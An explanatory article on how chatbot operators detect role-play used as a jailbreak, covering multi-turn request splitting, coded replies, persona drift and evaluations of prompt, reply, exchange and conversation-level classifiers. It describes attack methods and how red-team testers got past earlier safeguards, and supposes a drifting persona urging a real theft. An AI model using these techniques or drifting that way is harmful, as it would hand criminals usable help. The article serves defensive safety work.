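# Conversation-level classifiers and monitors for catching harmful role-play in deployed chatbots

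## How a role-play can hide a criminal request

Companies that run chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon or breaking into a building, and add software that checks what users write and what the chatbot answers. Role-play, in which the user, the chatbot or both speak as characters or inside an invented setting, makes this checking harder. Most role-play has nothing to do with crime, but some users present a request for real criminal help as a character's words, often spread over several messages so that no single one looks harmful. Companies and researchers build conversation-level classifiers and monitors to catch these requests by judging the dialogue as a whole.

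Role-play is more common on some services than on others. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted about 1.1 million sampled messages by topic and classed 0.4% of them as games and role play, with fiction writing counted separately. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 0.4% is roughly ten million messages a day. The share is much higher on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models from many developers. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, attribute to role-play about 52% of the text that open-weight models (models anyone can download) processed there in mid-2025. That figure calls for some caution because OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz produced the study themselves, and because the role-play label, which an automatic tagger assigns from the first 1,000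 characters of a prompt, also covers adult material.

Crime is a common theme in role-play. Character.AI is a platform with over 20 million active users, where people build characters for others to talk to. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined creators' descriptions of 1,468 of its most popular characters. They found that 8% were mafia or other organised criminals and that 22% had an explicit link to violence. The descriptions show what creators wanted, but not what the characters wrote in chats. In Reddit posts that the same researchers collected, users talked about romance and shared storytelling, and one described replaying situations that had once set off mental health episodes, in a place where nobody could get hurt. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), on young people who use the platform, describes creative, boundary-testing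 and emotional play, including scenes written for several characters at once. A filter that blocked every organised-crime character would remove about 8% of the platform's most popular characters, though presumably very few of the people talking to them want to take part in organised crime.

Role-play can also serve as a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or staging a request that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Many automated jailbreaks add strings of odd characters to a prompt, which a filter can detect statistically. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, point out that a filter can't detect role-play prompts this way because they read as ordinary fluent text. When the user splits the request over several messages, each message may be harmless on its own, and the intent may show only across the conversation.

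Ordinary messages can also depend on earlier ones for their meaning. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "10 more" after asking for things to do with teenagers. The message is meaningless without the earlier request, so the researchers gave their classifiers up to ten earlier messages as context.

### A heist novel in six turns

An invented case shows why the choice of input matters. A turn here is one user message with its reply. In the first turn, a user asks for help with a heist novel and wants the chatbot to play Marta, a retired burglar who is training a crew of four. In the second, the crew meets and Marta explains why she quit. In the third, the user moves the robbery from a made-up bank to a real jeweller's shop, saying local readers will enjoy it. In the fourth, the user asks for the alarm in the book to be the same make as the one in the real shop.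 In the fifth, Marta tells the crew how she would deal with the alarm, but the reply gives only as much detail as a film would, with Marta listening and waiting and a light going out.

In the sixth message, the user asks for only Marta's list, without the scene-setting, adapted for two people instead of four and for this Saturday. The chatbot writes short numbered steps that don't name the shop or the alarm, because the earlier turns already established both.

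| Input to the filter | What that input contains | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Last message only | A request to cut description and change the size of a crew | Allow |
| Last reply only | Terse steps with no building, device or purpose named | Allow, perhaps with a raised score |
| Last exchange | An editing request, answered with steps that two people could follow on a given day | Unclear |
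| Whole dialogue | A real shop, its actual alarm, a story that falls away, and a plan cut down to two people | Flag |

An exchange is a reply together with the input that led to it, and the designer decides how much of the earlier dialogue that input includes, up to all of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic began to include more context. Anthropic's earlier safeguard used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past the prompt check by scattering a request through harmless material, and past the reply check by having the model word its answer so that it made sense only beside the question. When a single classifier assessed the reply in its conversational context instead, testers hired to break the safeguards found serious holes at about half the earlier rate per query. The counts were small, 13 holes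 against 2, so the ratio is imprecise. The improvement is consistent with the heist, where neither the last prompt nor the last reply reveals much on its own.

More context doesn't always reveal a user's intent. Many honest novelists set robberies in real streets, and a monitor that intervened at the third turn would penalize them for doing research. The sixth turn is the closure turn, the first at which the dialogue, including the reply about to be sent, contains enough to enable the harm. A monitor that intervenes then can withhold the list, which the user would otherwise have by the next turn.

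A criminal request can also be split across conversations. Our user could write the novel on Monday and ask for the list in a new chat on Thursday, and then only the account would connect the two. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this problem in ChatGPT, where one message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. A safeguard can therefore judge four units: the message, the exchange, the conversation and the account.

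### Dark fiction, wrappers and drift

People often confuse dark fiction with wrappers, but the two call for different responses. Dark fiction can be extremely violent without giving the reader anything usable. If Marta's crew had shot a guard in an invented bank, the scene would be grimmer than anything in the six turns above, but it wouldn't help a burglar. A wrapper is fiction used to deliver usable help, like the finished heist dialogue, which contains no violence. Grim language is therefore a poor guide to danger, though it is harder to say exactly where usable help begins.

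Drift is a problem with the chatbot more than with the request. A persona is the character a chatbot presents, either its default one or one the user asked for. Over a long chat, a model given the persona of Marta, a burglar, may stop treating her as a role. It may urge the user to attempt a real theft, or answer a sincere question about money troubles as a burglar would, even if the user wanted neither.

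*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) helps distinguish these cases by giving each conversation two separate labels, one for intent (someone tries to cause or obtain harm) and one for content (harmful material appears in the conversation). Harmless dark fiction gets neither label. A wrapper that worked gets both, and one that the model refused gets only the intent label. Drift will often get only the content label, and a safeguard that checks only for harmful intent would miss those cases.

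A yes-or-no label may also reveal drift too late. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used one language model to label another's replies. Its labels for whether a reply refused or complied with a harmful request matched human reviewers' labels in 71 of 72 cases. The researchers still added a second scorer with a scale from 1 to 7, because a reply can become more self-serving while remaining acceptable. Their test questions covered a model's self-interest, its attitude to oversight and its handling of harmful requests, so the result applies to role-play only by analogy. But if Marta became a little more persuasive every ten turns, a yes-or-no label would hide that gradual change.

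### The order of the safeguards

The innermost safeguard is the model's own trained refusal. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to still answer factual or historical questions without operational detail. In the heist, a well-trained model might decline the sixth message on its own, or offer another atmospheric scene instead.

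The next check is on the prompt, before the model replies. Developers often use a guard model for this, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not under a safety policy. The check takes little compute, but a harmful prompt does not always get a harmful answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and labelled the 41,944 resulting pairs of prompt and reply. Just over half of the prompts were labelled malicious, yet only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models. Prompt labels and reply labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, partly because many prompts were labelled malicious for trying to override the model's instructions, not for requesting something dangerous. Given only the prompt, four of the five classifiers trained in the study had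 a precision of 46 to 49%, so more than half of what they would have blocked was safe. With the reply added, precision rose to between 58 and 64%.

The check on the reply can run while the model is writing or once it has finished. Waiting gives the classifier the most evidence, but the operator pays for a full reply that it may discard. Mishra and colleagues tested classifiers on partial replies and found that after 30% of a reply, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full-reply score on a measure that summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. They tested only single prompts, and a role-play reply may open with nothing but scenery, so an early verdict could be less reliable there.

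A monitor for the whole dialogue sits above these checks, and the heist looks like one plan only at this level. There are two main designs. A conversation-level classifier takes the dialogue so far as its input. A trajectory monitor keeps a running state or score and updates it after every turn, so the score can rise a little each time the user mentions a real shop, mentions a real alarm or drops the plot.

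The last step is human review. When OpenAI's automated systems flag a conversation or an account, trained reviewers examine the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, pass it on for closer study or ban the user, and in a few cases OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI includes this step because automated systems can detect a signal but miss intent or nuance, and role-play produces many such signals.

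### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of the automated checks produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) defines such a threshold, τ, for an ongoing conversation. After each message *t*, the detector estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the conversation so far is a jailbreak, and it raises an alert the first time *p*ₜ ≥ τ. A lower τ gives earlier alerts but more false ones.

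Suppose a monitor goes through 1,000 test conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The counts are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 90 of 135, or about 67%. With a higher threshold, the monitor might flag 70 harmful conversations and 9 harmless ones. Recall would then fall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 1%, while precision would rise to about 89%. The monitor would miss 30 would-be burglars instead of 10, but it would stop 36 fewer harmless role-plays.

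Hu and colleagues, who work for the security company Zscaler, report 95.90% precision and 92.10% recall for their own detector on 14,038 conversations. Precision depends on how common harmful conversations are, so a figure from a test set will not carry over to live traffic, where they are much rarer. Recall depends on which conversations the test set counts as harmful. Some test sets include any conversation in which the user tried a jailbreak, others only those in which the model complied, and a monitor can do well by one definition and badly by the other.

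An operator can also set a threshold by first deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the systems resisted attacks. That refusal rate is an average over all kinds of use, and the rate for people writing crime fiction could be much higher.

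## What counts as harmful role-play

A classifier learns what harm is from labelled examples, so someone must first decide which conversations to label harmful. In the heist dialogue, most people would agree that the sixth turn is harmful, when the user gets a short plan for Saturday. They might well disagree about the third, when the user moves the robbery to a real shop. If the labellers mark the third turn as harmful, the classifier will learn to flag novelists who use real streets. Adjusting the threshold won't fix this, because the classifier will have learned the wrong distinction between harmful and harmless role-play.

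### Turning a written policy into labels

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic safeguard that used separate classifiers for prompts and replies. Anthropic produced labelled examples for it from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that name the permitted and restricted kinds of content. In the paper's example, on chemical weapons, the restricted kinds include acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while the permitted kinds include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The researchers consider the permitted list essential for limiting needless refusals, since a classifier trained only on the restricted list could treat chemistry itself as dangerous.

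The researchers then used a "helpful-only" language model, which is not trained to refuse, to write the examples, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write much of the material. The model wrote questions across the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and a second model filtered out accidental refusals. Labeling the examples took almost no extra work, because the model wrote each one to fit a known category.

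The researchers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and by rewriting them with known jailbreak techniques. These changes keep the meaning, so the original labels still apply. The researchers also use another model to generate new attacks, some spread over several turns, and add harmless text from outside contractors.

The last step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on the labelled examples. For the reply classifier, let *t*₁ … *t*ₙ be the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a reply, and let *y* be 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After each token *t*ₖ, the classifier estimates *p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁ … *t*ₖ), the probability that the full reply will be harmful given the part written so far. Training penalizes the gap between that estimate and *y* at every position. A reply that becomes harmful only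 in its last paragraph therefore counts as harmful from its first word, so the classifier learns which openings tend to lead to harmful text. This makes harmless examples especially important for role-play. If burglars' dens appeared in the training data only in replies that ended in working plans, the classifier would give a higher score to any reply that mentioned one.

With a constitution on chemical weapons, the classifiers raised the refusal rate on jailbreak attempts kept out of training from 14% to over 95%. Refusals on Anthropic's live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data. Rules for ordinary crime are harder to write. A chemist can list restricted chemicals, but burglars and locksmiths use many of the same tools, so the results may not carry over to heist stories.

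### Guard models that read the policy

An operator can also give the guard model a policy along with the text to be classified. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers two open-weight models that work this way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reason about how the policy applies before giving a label. If the policy flags too many novelists, the operator can rewrite a paragraph of it instead of building a new training set. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, such a change takes hours instead of weeks. OpenAI has a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the company often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model.

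OpenAI tested these models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The larger open model got 46.3% of cases right, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode 43.2%. This scoring understates how accurate the models are on each policy. For example, a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right in only 48% of cases. On two public moderation test sets, the larger open model scored 82.9% and 79.3% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. OpenAI gives no separate score for fiction or role-play, where a policy is probably hardest to apply.

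According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy, and this reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything. The company therefore uses smaller classifiers to select the content Safety Reasoner examines. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for highly nuanced subjects, for developers with few training examples, and for cases where a good, explainable label matters more than speed. OpenAI also warns that a model's written reasoning can include invented content, such as language that doesn't match the policy it was given, so a reviewer can't treat the reasoning as a faithful account of how the model applied the rules.

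### Tests for telling fiction from help

Policy writers need a test that separates fiction from actual help with something harmful, whether a model learns the policy from examples or reads it each time. They could base the test on the theme, the user's stated intent, the amount of usable detail, or whether the help would work outside the story. The table applies these four tests to invented cases.

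| Case | Theme | Stated intent | Usable detail | Works outside the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier describes a massacre in an imaginary war | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A wizard gives exact quantities for a potion of made-up herbs | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Marta, the retired burglar, gives her short list for Saturday | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| A character in a novel gives a stirring speech to recruit for a real terrorist group | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |
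| The user, playing a duke, announces that he will kill his rival at dawn | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |

Theme is probably the easiest of these for a classifier to learn, because the evidence is in the vocabulary. It is also the least useful for finding criminal help, because it flags the soldier and the duke, and flags Marta five turns too early. But a theme test makes sense when the depiction itself is the harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for how its models should behave, bars sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real". An archived Anthropic usage policy, since replaced, forbade users to depict child abuse and named role-play with the model as one way of promoting abusive relationships with children.

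Stated intent matters more in OpenAI's rules on crime. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the model should answer this school geometry question. In another, the user says they want to build the bomb and need the volume to buy enough explosive, and the model should refuse. OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has indicated an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it. If the purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume good intentions, and it should never question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse.

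Fiction makes this test less reliable because a user planning a real burglary has good reason not to mention it, while an honest writer's characters often announce crimes. A monitor also has to distinguish the user's own words from the character's, or it will flag the duke. It could treat the duke's threat as part of the play and give more weight to anything the user writes out of character, but users don't always mark the change. When our user asks for the list without the scene-setting, the request could come from a writer tidying notes or from someone who no longer needs the story as cover.

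Whether the chatbot speaks as itself or as a character matters much less when the harm lies in instructions than when it lies in endorsement, because the same steps work equally well in either voice. Under OpenAI's rules, the model may quote a line of extremist propaganda if it clearly marks the quotation and explains why the line is harmful, but it may not write a recruiting pamphlet, even with a disclaimer.

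In the *Model Spec*, the main test for instructions is whether they contain usable detail. The model should not give detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities, whatever the context. For example, it may give a general overview of methamphetamine but not a recipe with quantities, temperatures or durations. Evaluators can also score detail, as Sharma and colleagues did by giving replies a point for each match with a list of the technical points a useful answer would contain. But counting exact-looking steps would flag the wizard, and could pass Marta's last reply if the count left out the earlier turns.

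The last column seems to give the right verdict in all five cases. Its test is whether anything left would do real harm once the characters and setting are removed. This is also the hardest test to apply, because both the classifier and the people who label its training data would have to determine whether Marta's method defeats that make of alarm. In practice they would probably fall back on whether the method looks plausible, which is close to the usable-detail test.

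A chatbot need not refuse every request whose answer could help a criminal. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the model should list common ones without detailed instructions. A thief could pose as a shopkeeper to get the same list. OpenAI accepts that risk because it would be impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused. It treats such deception as misuse by the user, which may lead to action against the account. A conversation monitor might still catch the thief if later questions shifted from spotting the methods to using them.

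### What published rules permit

OpenAI's rules treat fiction differently depending on what it contains. The model may describe extreme gore where an artistic context makes it appropriate, so the soldier's massacre could be acceptable in a war novel. An artistic context doesn't excuse detailed instructions for a crime. For extremist material, the rules allow critical or factual discussion in settings such as news reporting, historical analysis and education, but they don't list fiction, so it is somewhat unclear whether the recruiting speech is allowed. A novelist may need a persuasive recruiter for the plot to make sense, but someone could copy the speech into a real campaign.

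OpenAI makes an exception for editing. It wants the model to translate, summarize or reformat material that users supply themselves, even if the model would not have written it, because the users already have it. The exception excludes adding new disallowed material and refining dangerous details. It therefore doesn't cover the sixth message in the heist, even though that message sounds like an editing request, because the user supplied no plan and the chatbot would have to fill in missing steps and adapt them for two people. A classifier can't apply this rule without knowing who wrote the earlier text.

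In its April 2026 statement on violence, OpenAI distinguished between fictional, historical, political, personal and potentially dangerous discussion of violence. The company says it trains ChatGPT to set limits once such discussion turns into threats, possible harm to other people or plans for a real act. Applying this standard depends on how the conversation develops, so it suits a monitor that follows the whole dialogue better than a filter that checks one message at a time. People could still disagree about the heist, because the real shop in the third turn could be either part of a plan or a detail added for realism.

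Anthropic's usage policy prohibits designing, producing or planning the deployment of explosives and of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also prohibits inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism. These rules mostly concern what a user does with the service. A bombing in a thriller doesn't by itself break them, but a working bomb design would, even if a character delivered it. Speeches are harder to judge because writing a convincing extremist character and promoting that character's cause can produce the same text.

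### Stories that are harmful only as a whole

Even a good detail test could miss a lot of harmful content, as a study of picture stories shows. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examines image generators that let a user build a comic one panel at a time. In one three-panel example, a newsreader holds up a photograph of a cat, captions it as a pet in Europe, and then, with a mocking smile, calls it food in China. Each panel looks like an ordinary news cartoon on its own. In order, they make a racist joke about Chinese people, though none of them contains instructions for anything.

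The researchers started from 4,151 posts on an online message board. Two annotators kept only posts that had at least two parts and whose overall meaning depended on how those parts were related. From these, they kept the posts whose complete narrative was hateful or otherwise harmful to a group. After dropping nine for legal and ethical reasons, the researchers had 55 stories, which they turned into 330 sequences of ordinary-looking prompts in two languages and three visual styles. They tested five leading image generators. Each completed the harmful story in more than 80% of the picture sets it produced, and the most capable did so in 99.0%.

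The researchers then tested detectors on 969 hateful picture sets and 990 harmless ones. Dedicated image-safety models had a recall of 34.9% at best, and one of them, Llama Guard 4, caught only 1.4%. A strong general-purpose model that can interpret images reached 67.5%. A monitor that read the user's accumulated prompts, and could end the session before the last panel, reached 97.3% with a false-positive rate of 1.82%. Part of that gain probably comes from the prompts, which describe what a detector must otherwise infer from pictures. When the researchers' own method judged the finished pictures together, without the prompts, its recall was 80.2%. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so real users' stories may be less tidy and harder to catch.

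The finding about hateful comics matters for anyone who labels role-play, even though the harm differs from that of a burglary plan. If the annotators had labelled the panels separately, they would have marked nearly all of them harmless, and a classifier trained on those labels would have passed the finished story. The same would happen with the heist if labellers judged each of its six messages alone. Labels for a conversation-level classifier therefore have to come from people or models that have read the whole conversation.

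### Separating role-play from harm

Whether a conversation is role-play is a separate question from whether it is harmful. Marta explaining why she quit is harmless role-play, but her list for Saturday is harmful. Someone who asks outright for a way past the same alarm isn't role-playing, but the answer could do just as much harm.

A classifier can easily confuse the two. If nearly every role-play in its training data is a jailbreak, it can score well by treating characters and quotation marks as signs of harm. The error wouldn't show up on a test set with the same imbalance, only when ordinary players began to use the service. The remedy is to train and test on hard negatives, which are harmless examples made to resemble harmful ones. Leng and colleagues made theirs by changing each story just enough to remove its hateful meaning, while keeping its panels and most of its surface content.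 For the heist, a hard negative might keep Marta, the real street and the crew, but end with the robbery going wrong. A good training set would also include plain requests for criminal help, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the absence of a story as a sign that a request is harmless.

### Refusing role-play to a whole group

A company can avoid much of this work by refusing to role-play with some users. OpenAI began doing this in August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot for people under 18. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, says in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that the model "should not role-play with a teen". Outside testers found that this block worked but criticized most of the other safeguards.

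The scope of the ban is unclear. OpenAI's earlier post, *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, listed romantic or sexualized role-play among the subjects that called for extra care with younger users. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) names only romantic or sexualized role-play as blocked, and in it OpenAI promises to preserve teenagers' ability to learn, create and explore. Jonas's sentence would rule out a 15-year-old playing a detective with the chatbot, but the written announcement would seem to allow it.

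With a complete ban on role-play, the system would no longer have to guess whether a teenager writing about a burglar wanted a story or was disguising a request for help with a real burglary. The ban would also prevent the chatbot from drifting into a persona over a long chat. OpenAI gave different reasons in its announcement, mainly encouraging healthy relationships with real people and reducing emotional dependence on the chatbot, so any protection against criminal requests is a side benefit.

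The ban would mostly hurt teenagers who want nothing harmful. They would lose the creative and boundary-testing play that researchers have described among young people on Character.AI, and perhaps also practice conversations in a foreign language or mock interviews with historical figures. A user could still try to get the same list by asking for a short story about a burglary, which involves no role-play. Chatbot operators would still have to distinguish fiction from harmful help, and they would also have to decide which fiction counts as role-play.

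It also depends on knowing who is a teenager. ChatGPT for Teens covers people who say they are 13 to 17 and people whom OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates to be under 18. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, OpenAI hasn't published how accurate the system was in testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 users were under 18 and that the system classified 90% of teenagers and 90% of adults correctly. It would put 90 teenagers and 90 adults in the restricted version. Those adults would lose role-play by mistake, and the other 10 teenagers would keep it.

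## Classifiers that read prompts, replies and whole exchanges

Anthropic's early classifiers read prompts and replies separately, and its later ones read them together. Other developers give the whole transcript to a guard model, or to a general-purpose language model told to look for attacks.

### Checking the prompt

A prompt classifier runs before the chatbot answers. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the classifier is a language model that receives the entire input inside a template describing the task. If it flags the input, the chatbot never starts a reply.

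In the heist example, the classifier's input at the sixth turn would include the real shop and the alarm if the operator passes on the earlier messages. The classifier would still have to predict whether the chatbot was about to write a list that would work in reality or another harmless scene. Mishra and colleagues found that blocking prompts based on such predictions means refusing many that would have received a safe answer.

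A user can ask the chatbot to disguise its answer to get it past the check on the reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore also trained the prompt classifier to block inputs that try to set up coded communication or would make the reply impossible to understand without the prompt. A classifier might wrongly block fiction as a result, because thieves in novels use slang and agree on code words, which can look like a user arranging a disguised answer.

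### Checking the reply as the model writes it

Chatbots usually show their text as they write it, so waiting to check the complete reply would delay it for every user. Sharma and colleagues' reply classifier updates its estimate after each token, and the system stops the text when the estimate passes a threshold. The classifier keeps its calculations for earlier tokens, so each new one adds little work.

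The system can't take back a decision to stop. One version of the classifier reflects this by using the highest score so far as its estimate after token *k*:

*p*ₖ = max over *j* ≤ *k* of σ(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ⱼ is the raw score at token *j*, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The estimate can never fall as the reply continues, so one alarming sentence in a heist scene would count against the whole reply, even if the characters then abandoned the heist. Sharma and colleagues found that this version performed better than one using each token's own score. It is harder to train because the classifier learns from only the highest-scoring token in each reply. They suggest starting with each token's own score and moving gradually to the maximum.

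Stopping a reply also depends on the software around the classifier. During tests of an early version, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. That is roughly a hundred words, which would be enough for all of Marta's list. One tester seemed to have found a general way past the safeguard, but the researchers traced the result to this error.

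Even when the software works, a reply-only classifier can't see the question, so it would probably pass Marta's list.

### Checking the reply against the conversation

Separate checks on the prompt and the reply miss harm that shows only when the two are read together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of an answer about "food flavorings", which looks harmless unless the reader knows that the prompt uses the phrase to mean chemical reagents. A long role-play can also hide harm in this way without code words, as with Marta's list.

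Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two checks with a single exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone. If the prompt passes, the chatbot begins its reply, and the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the conversation and the reply so far. The system stops the reply if the score gets too high. Storing the calculations for text the classifier has already processed keeps the computation needed for repeated scoring manageable.

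The researchers also expected this design to catch requests a user had broken up and scattered through harmless text. The chatbot often has to reassemble the pieces at the start of its reply, and the result tends to resemble the coded messages that Anthropic's prompt classifiers had already learned to block. The exchange classifier therefore needed no special training, and the researchers used their prompt classifier unchanged.

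The new safeguard cost about 50% more to run than the one it replaced. The older system used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to read prompts and an even smaller internal model to read replies. In the new system, the Haiku-sized model reads both. Sharma and colleagues' original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, so a safeguard that costs 50% more would add about 36%.

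In return, testers found serious vulnerabilities at about half the earlier rate. The system also refused less traffic, 0.038% in its first week of live use compared with 0.073% for the older design. The comparison isn't exact because the two systems protected different Claude models. Part of the improvement may also have come from using a larger model to read the replies rather than from the added context.

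Anthropic built this classifier to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its rules and test questions all concern those weapons, so it would presumably let Marta's list through. It also couldn't tell a novelist from a burglar if both sent the same six messages and got the same replies.

### What earlier messages add

A better test of the value of context is to keep the detector the same and change only what it reads. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, did this with a detector that compares new text with groups of known examples. It converts each text into a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a position on a map, and training moves harmful and harmless texts apart. The centre of each group of examples serves as a prototype. If *d*ₕ is the distance from a new text to the nearest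 harmful prototype and *d*_b the distance to the nearest harmless one, the harm score is

*p* = exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / [exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + exp(−*d*_b/*T*)]

The score is 0.5 when the two distances are equal and rises as the text gets closer to the harmful prototype. *T* controls how sharply it rises.

Qiu and Li replayed test conversations one user message at a time. They scored each message alone, then repeated the test with all of the user's messages up to that point. A flag at any turn flagged the whole conversation.

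| Input to the detector | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest user message | 77.2% | 51.2% | 6.3% |
| All user messages so far | 89.3% | 22.0% | 4.2% |

With the conversation history, the detector's false-positive rate fell by more than half, but it missed only slightly fewer attacks. About half of the harmless conversations contained harmful or toxic words used innocently, and such words probably look worse without the messages around them. The detector still flagged 22% of harmless conversations, which would make it unusable on a real service.

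Some of the gain may come from the threshold, which Qiu and Li chose using complete prompts. These look more like an accumulated history than a single short message. The attacks in this test also relied on word-substitution ciphers, not role-play. A second classifier in the same study flagged every conversation whether or not it received the earlier messages.

### Guard models that read the whole dialogue

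Developers can also give a whole dialogue to an existing guard model, but this may not help much if the model was trained mainly on single messages. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, tested five existing models this way and compared them with STREAM, a moderator they had trained on dialogues. When a moderator detected a risk, the system added a warning to the user's latest message, and the chatbot could still answer or refuse.

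An attacking model then used three automated multi-turn methods to try to lead three chatbots towards harmful answers. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Moderator | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 84.7 | 80.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 66.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.3 | 78.0 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | 78.0 | 78.7 | 72.0 |
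| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.3 | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| STREAM | 40.7 | 58.0 | 57.3 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the small DeepSeek model before and after the further training that produced STREAM. Both versions read the same kind of dialogue, but the original barely protected GPT-4.1, while STREAM cut successful attacks by about half. Reading the full dialogue helped little until the model had learned to recognize a gradual attack.

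To train STREAM, Kuo and colleagues collected 2,177 dialogues produced by known attack methods. Human annotators marked whether each turn showed an intent to attack, assigned it to one or more of 37 categories of harm, and rated its severity from 0 to 10. Another language model then wrote reasoning to support these labels, and STREAM learned to produce similar reasoning along with a warning.

The annotators knew the attacker's goal before they started, but a live monitor has only the conversation so far. A moderator trained on their labels could therefore flag novelists too early. The dialogues also came from attack methods rather than ordinary users, so they offer few hard negatives (harmless conversations that resemble attacks).

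The success rates depend on how the chatbot responds to warnings as well as on detection, because a chatbot can ignore a correct warning. Llama Guard's warnings gave only a category of harm, while STREAM could describe the risk in more detail. Even with STREAM, one attack method succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 90% of attempts. With STREAM, GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, which suggests that it sometimes interfered with harmless questions.

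### A chatbot that assesses the dialogue first

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the chatbot itself to review the conversation before each reply, without showing the review to the user. The model first lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 types. These include hypothetical framing (which includes fiction and role-play), gradual escalation, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

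Next, the model makes the best case that the user means no harm and the best case that the user is trying to get forbidden help. It rates the plausibility of each separately from 1 to 10, so an ambiguous heist scenario could score 6 on both. Miah and colleagues included this step because a model that settles on one reading too early may only look for reasons to support it.

The model then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and declines or redirects at 4 or 5. A score of 3 means the conversation is heading towards harm but an ordinary answer to the latest message would still be safe. A score of 4 means a helpful answer would have to contain harmful material. In the heist example, the request for the real alarm might get a 3, and Marta could keep talking without giving technical details. The request for Saturday's list would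 probably get a 4.

These rules suit role-play fairly well. The number of warning signs doesn't determine the score, so a story isn't rated dangerous just because it is fiction. A fictional frame can't lower the score either.

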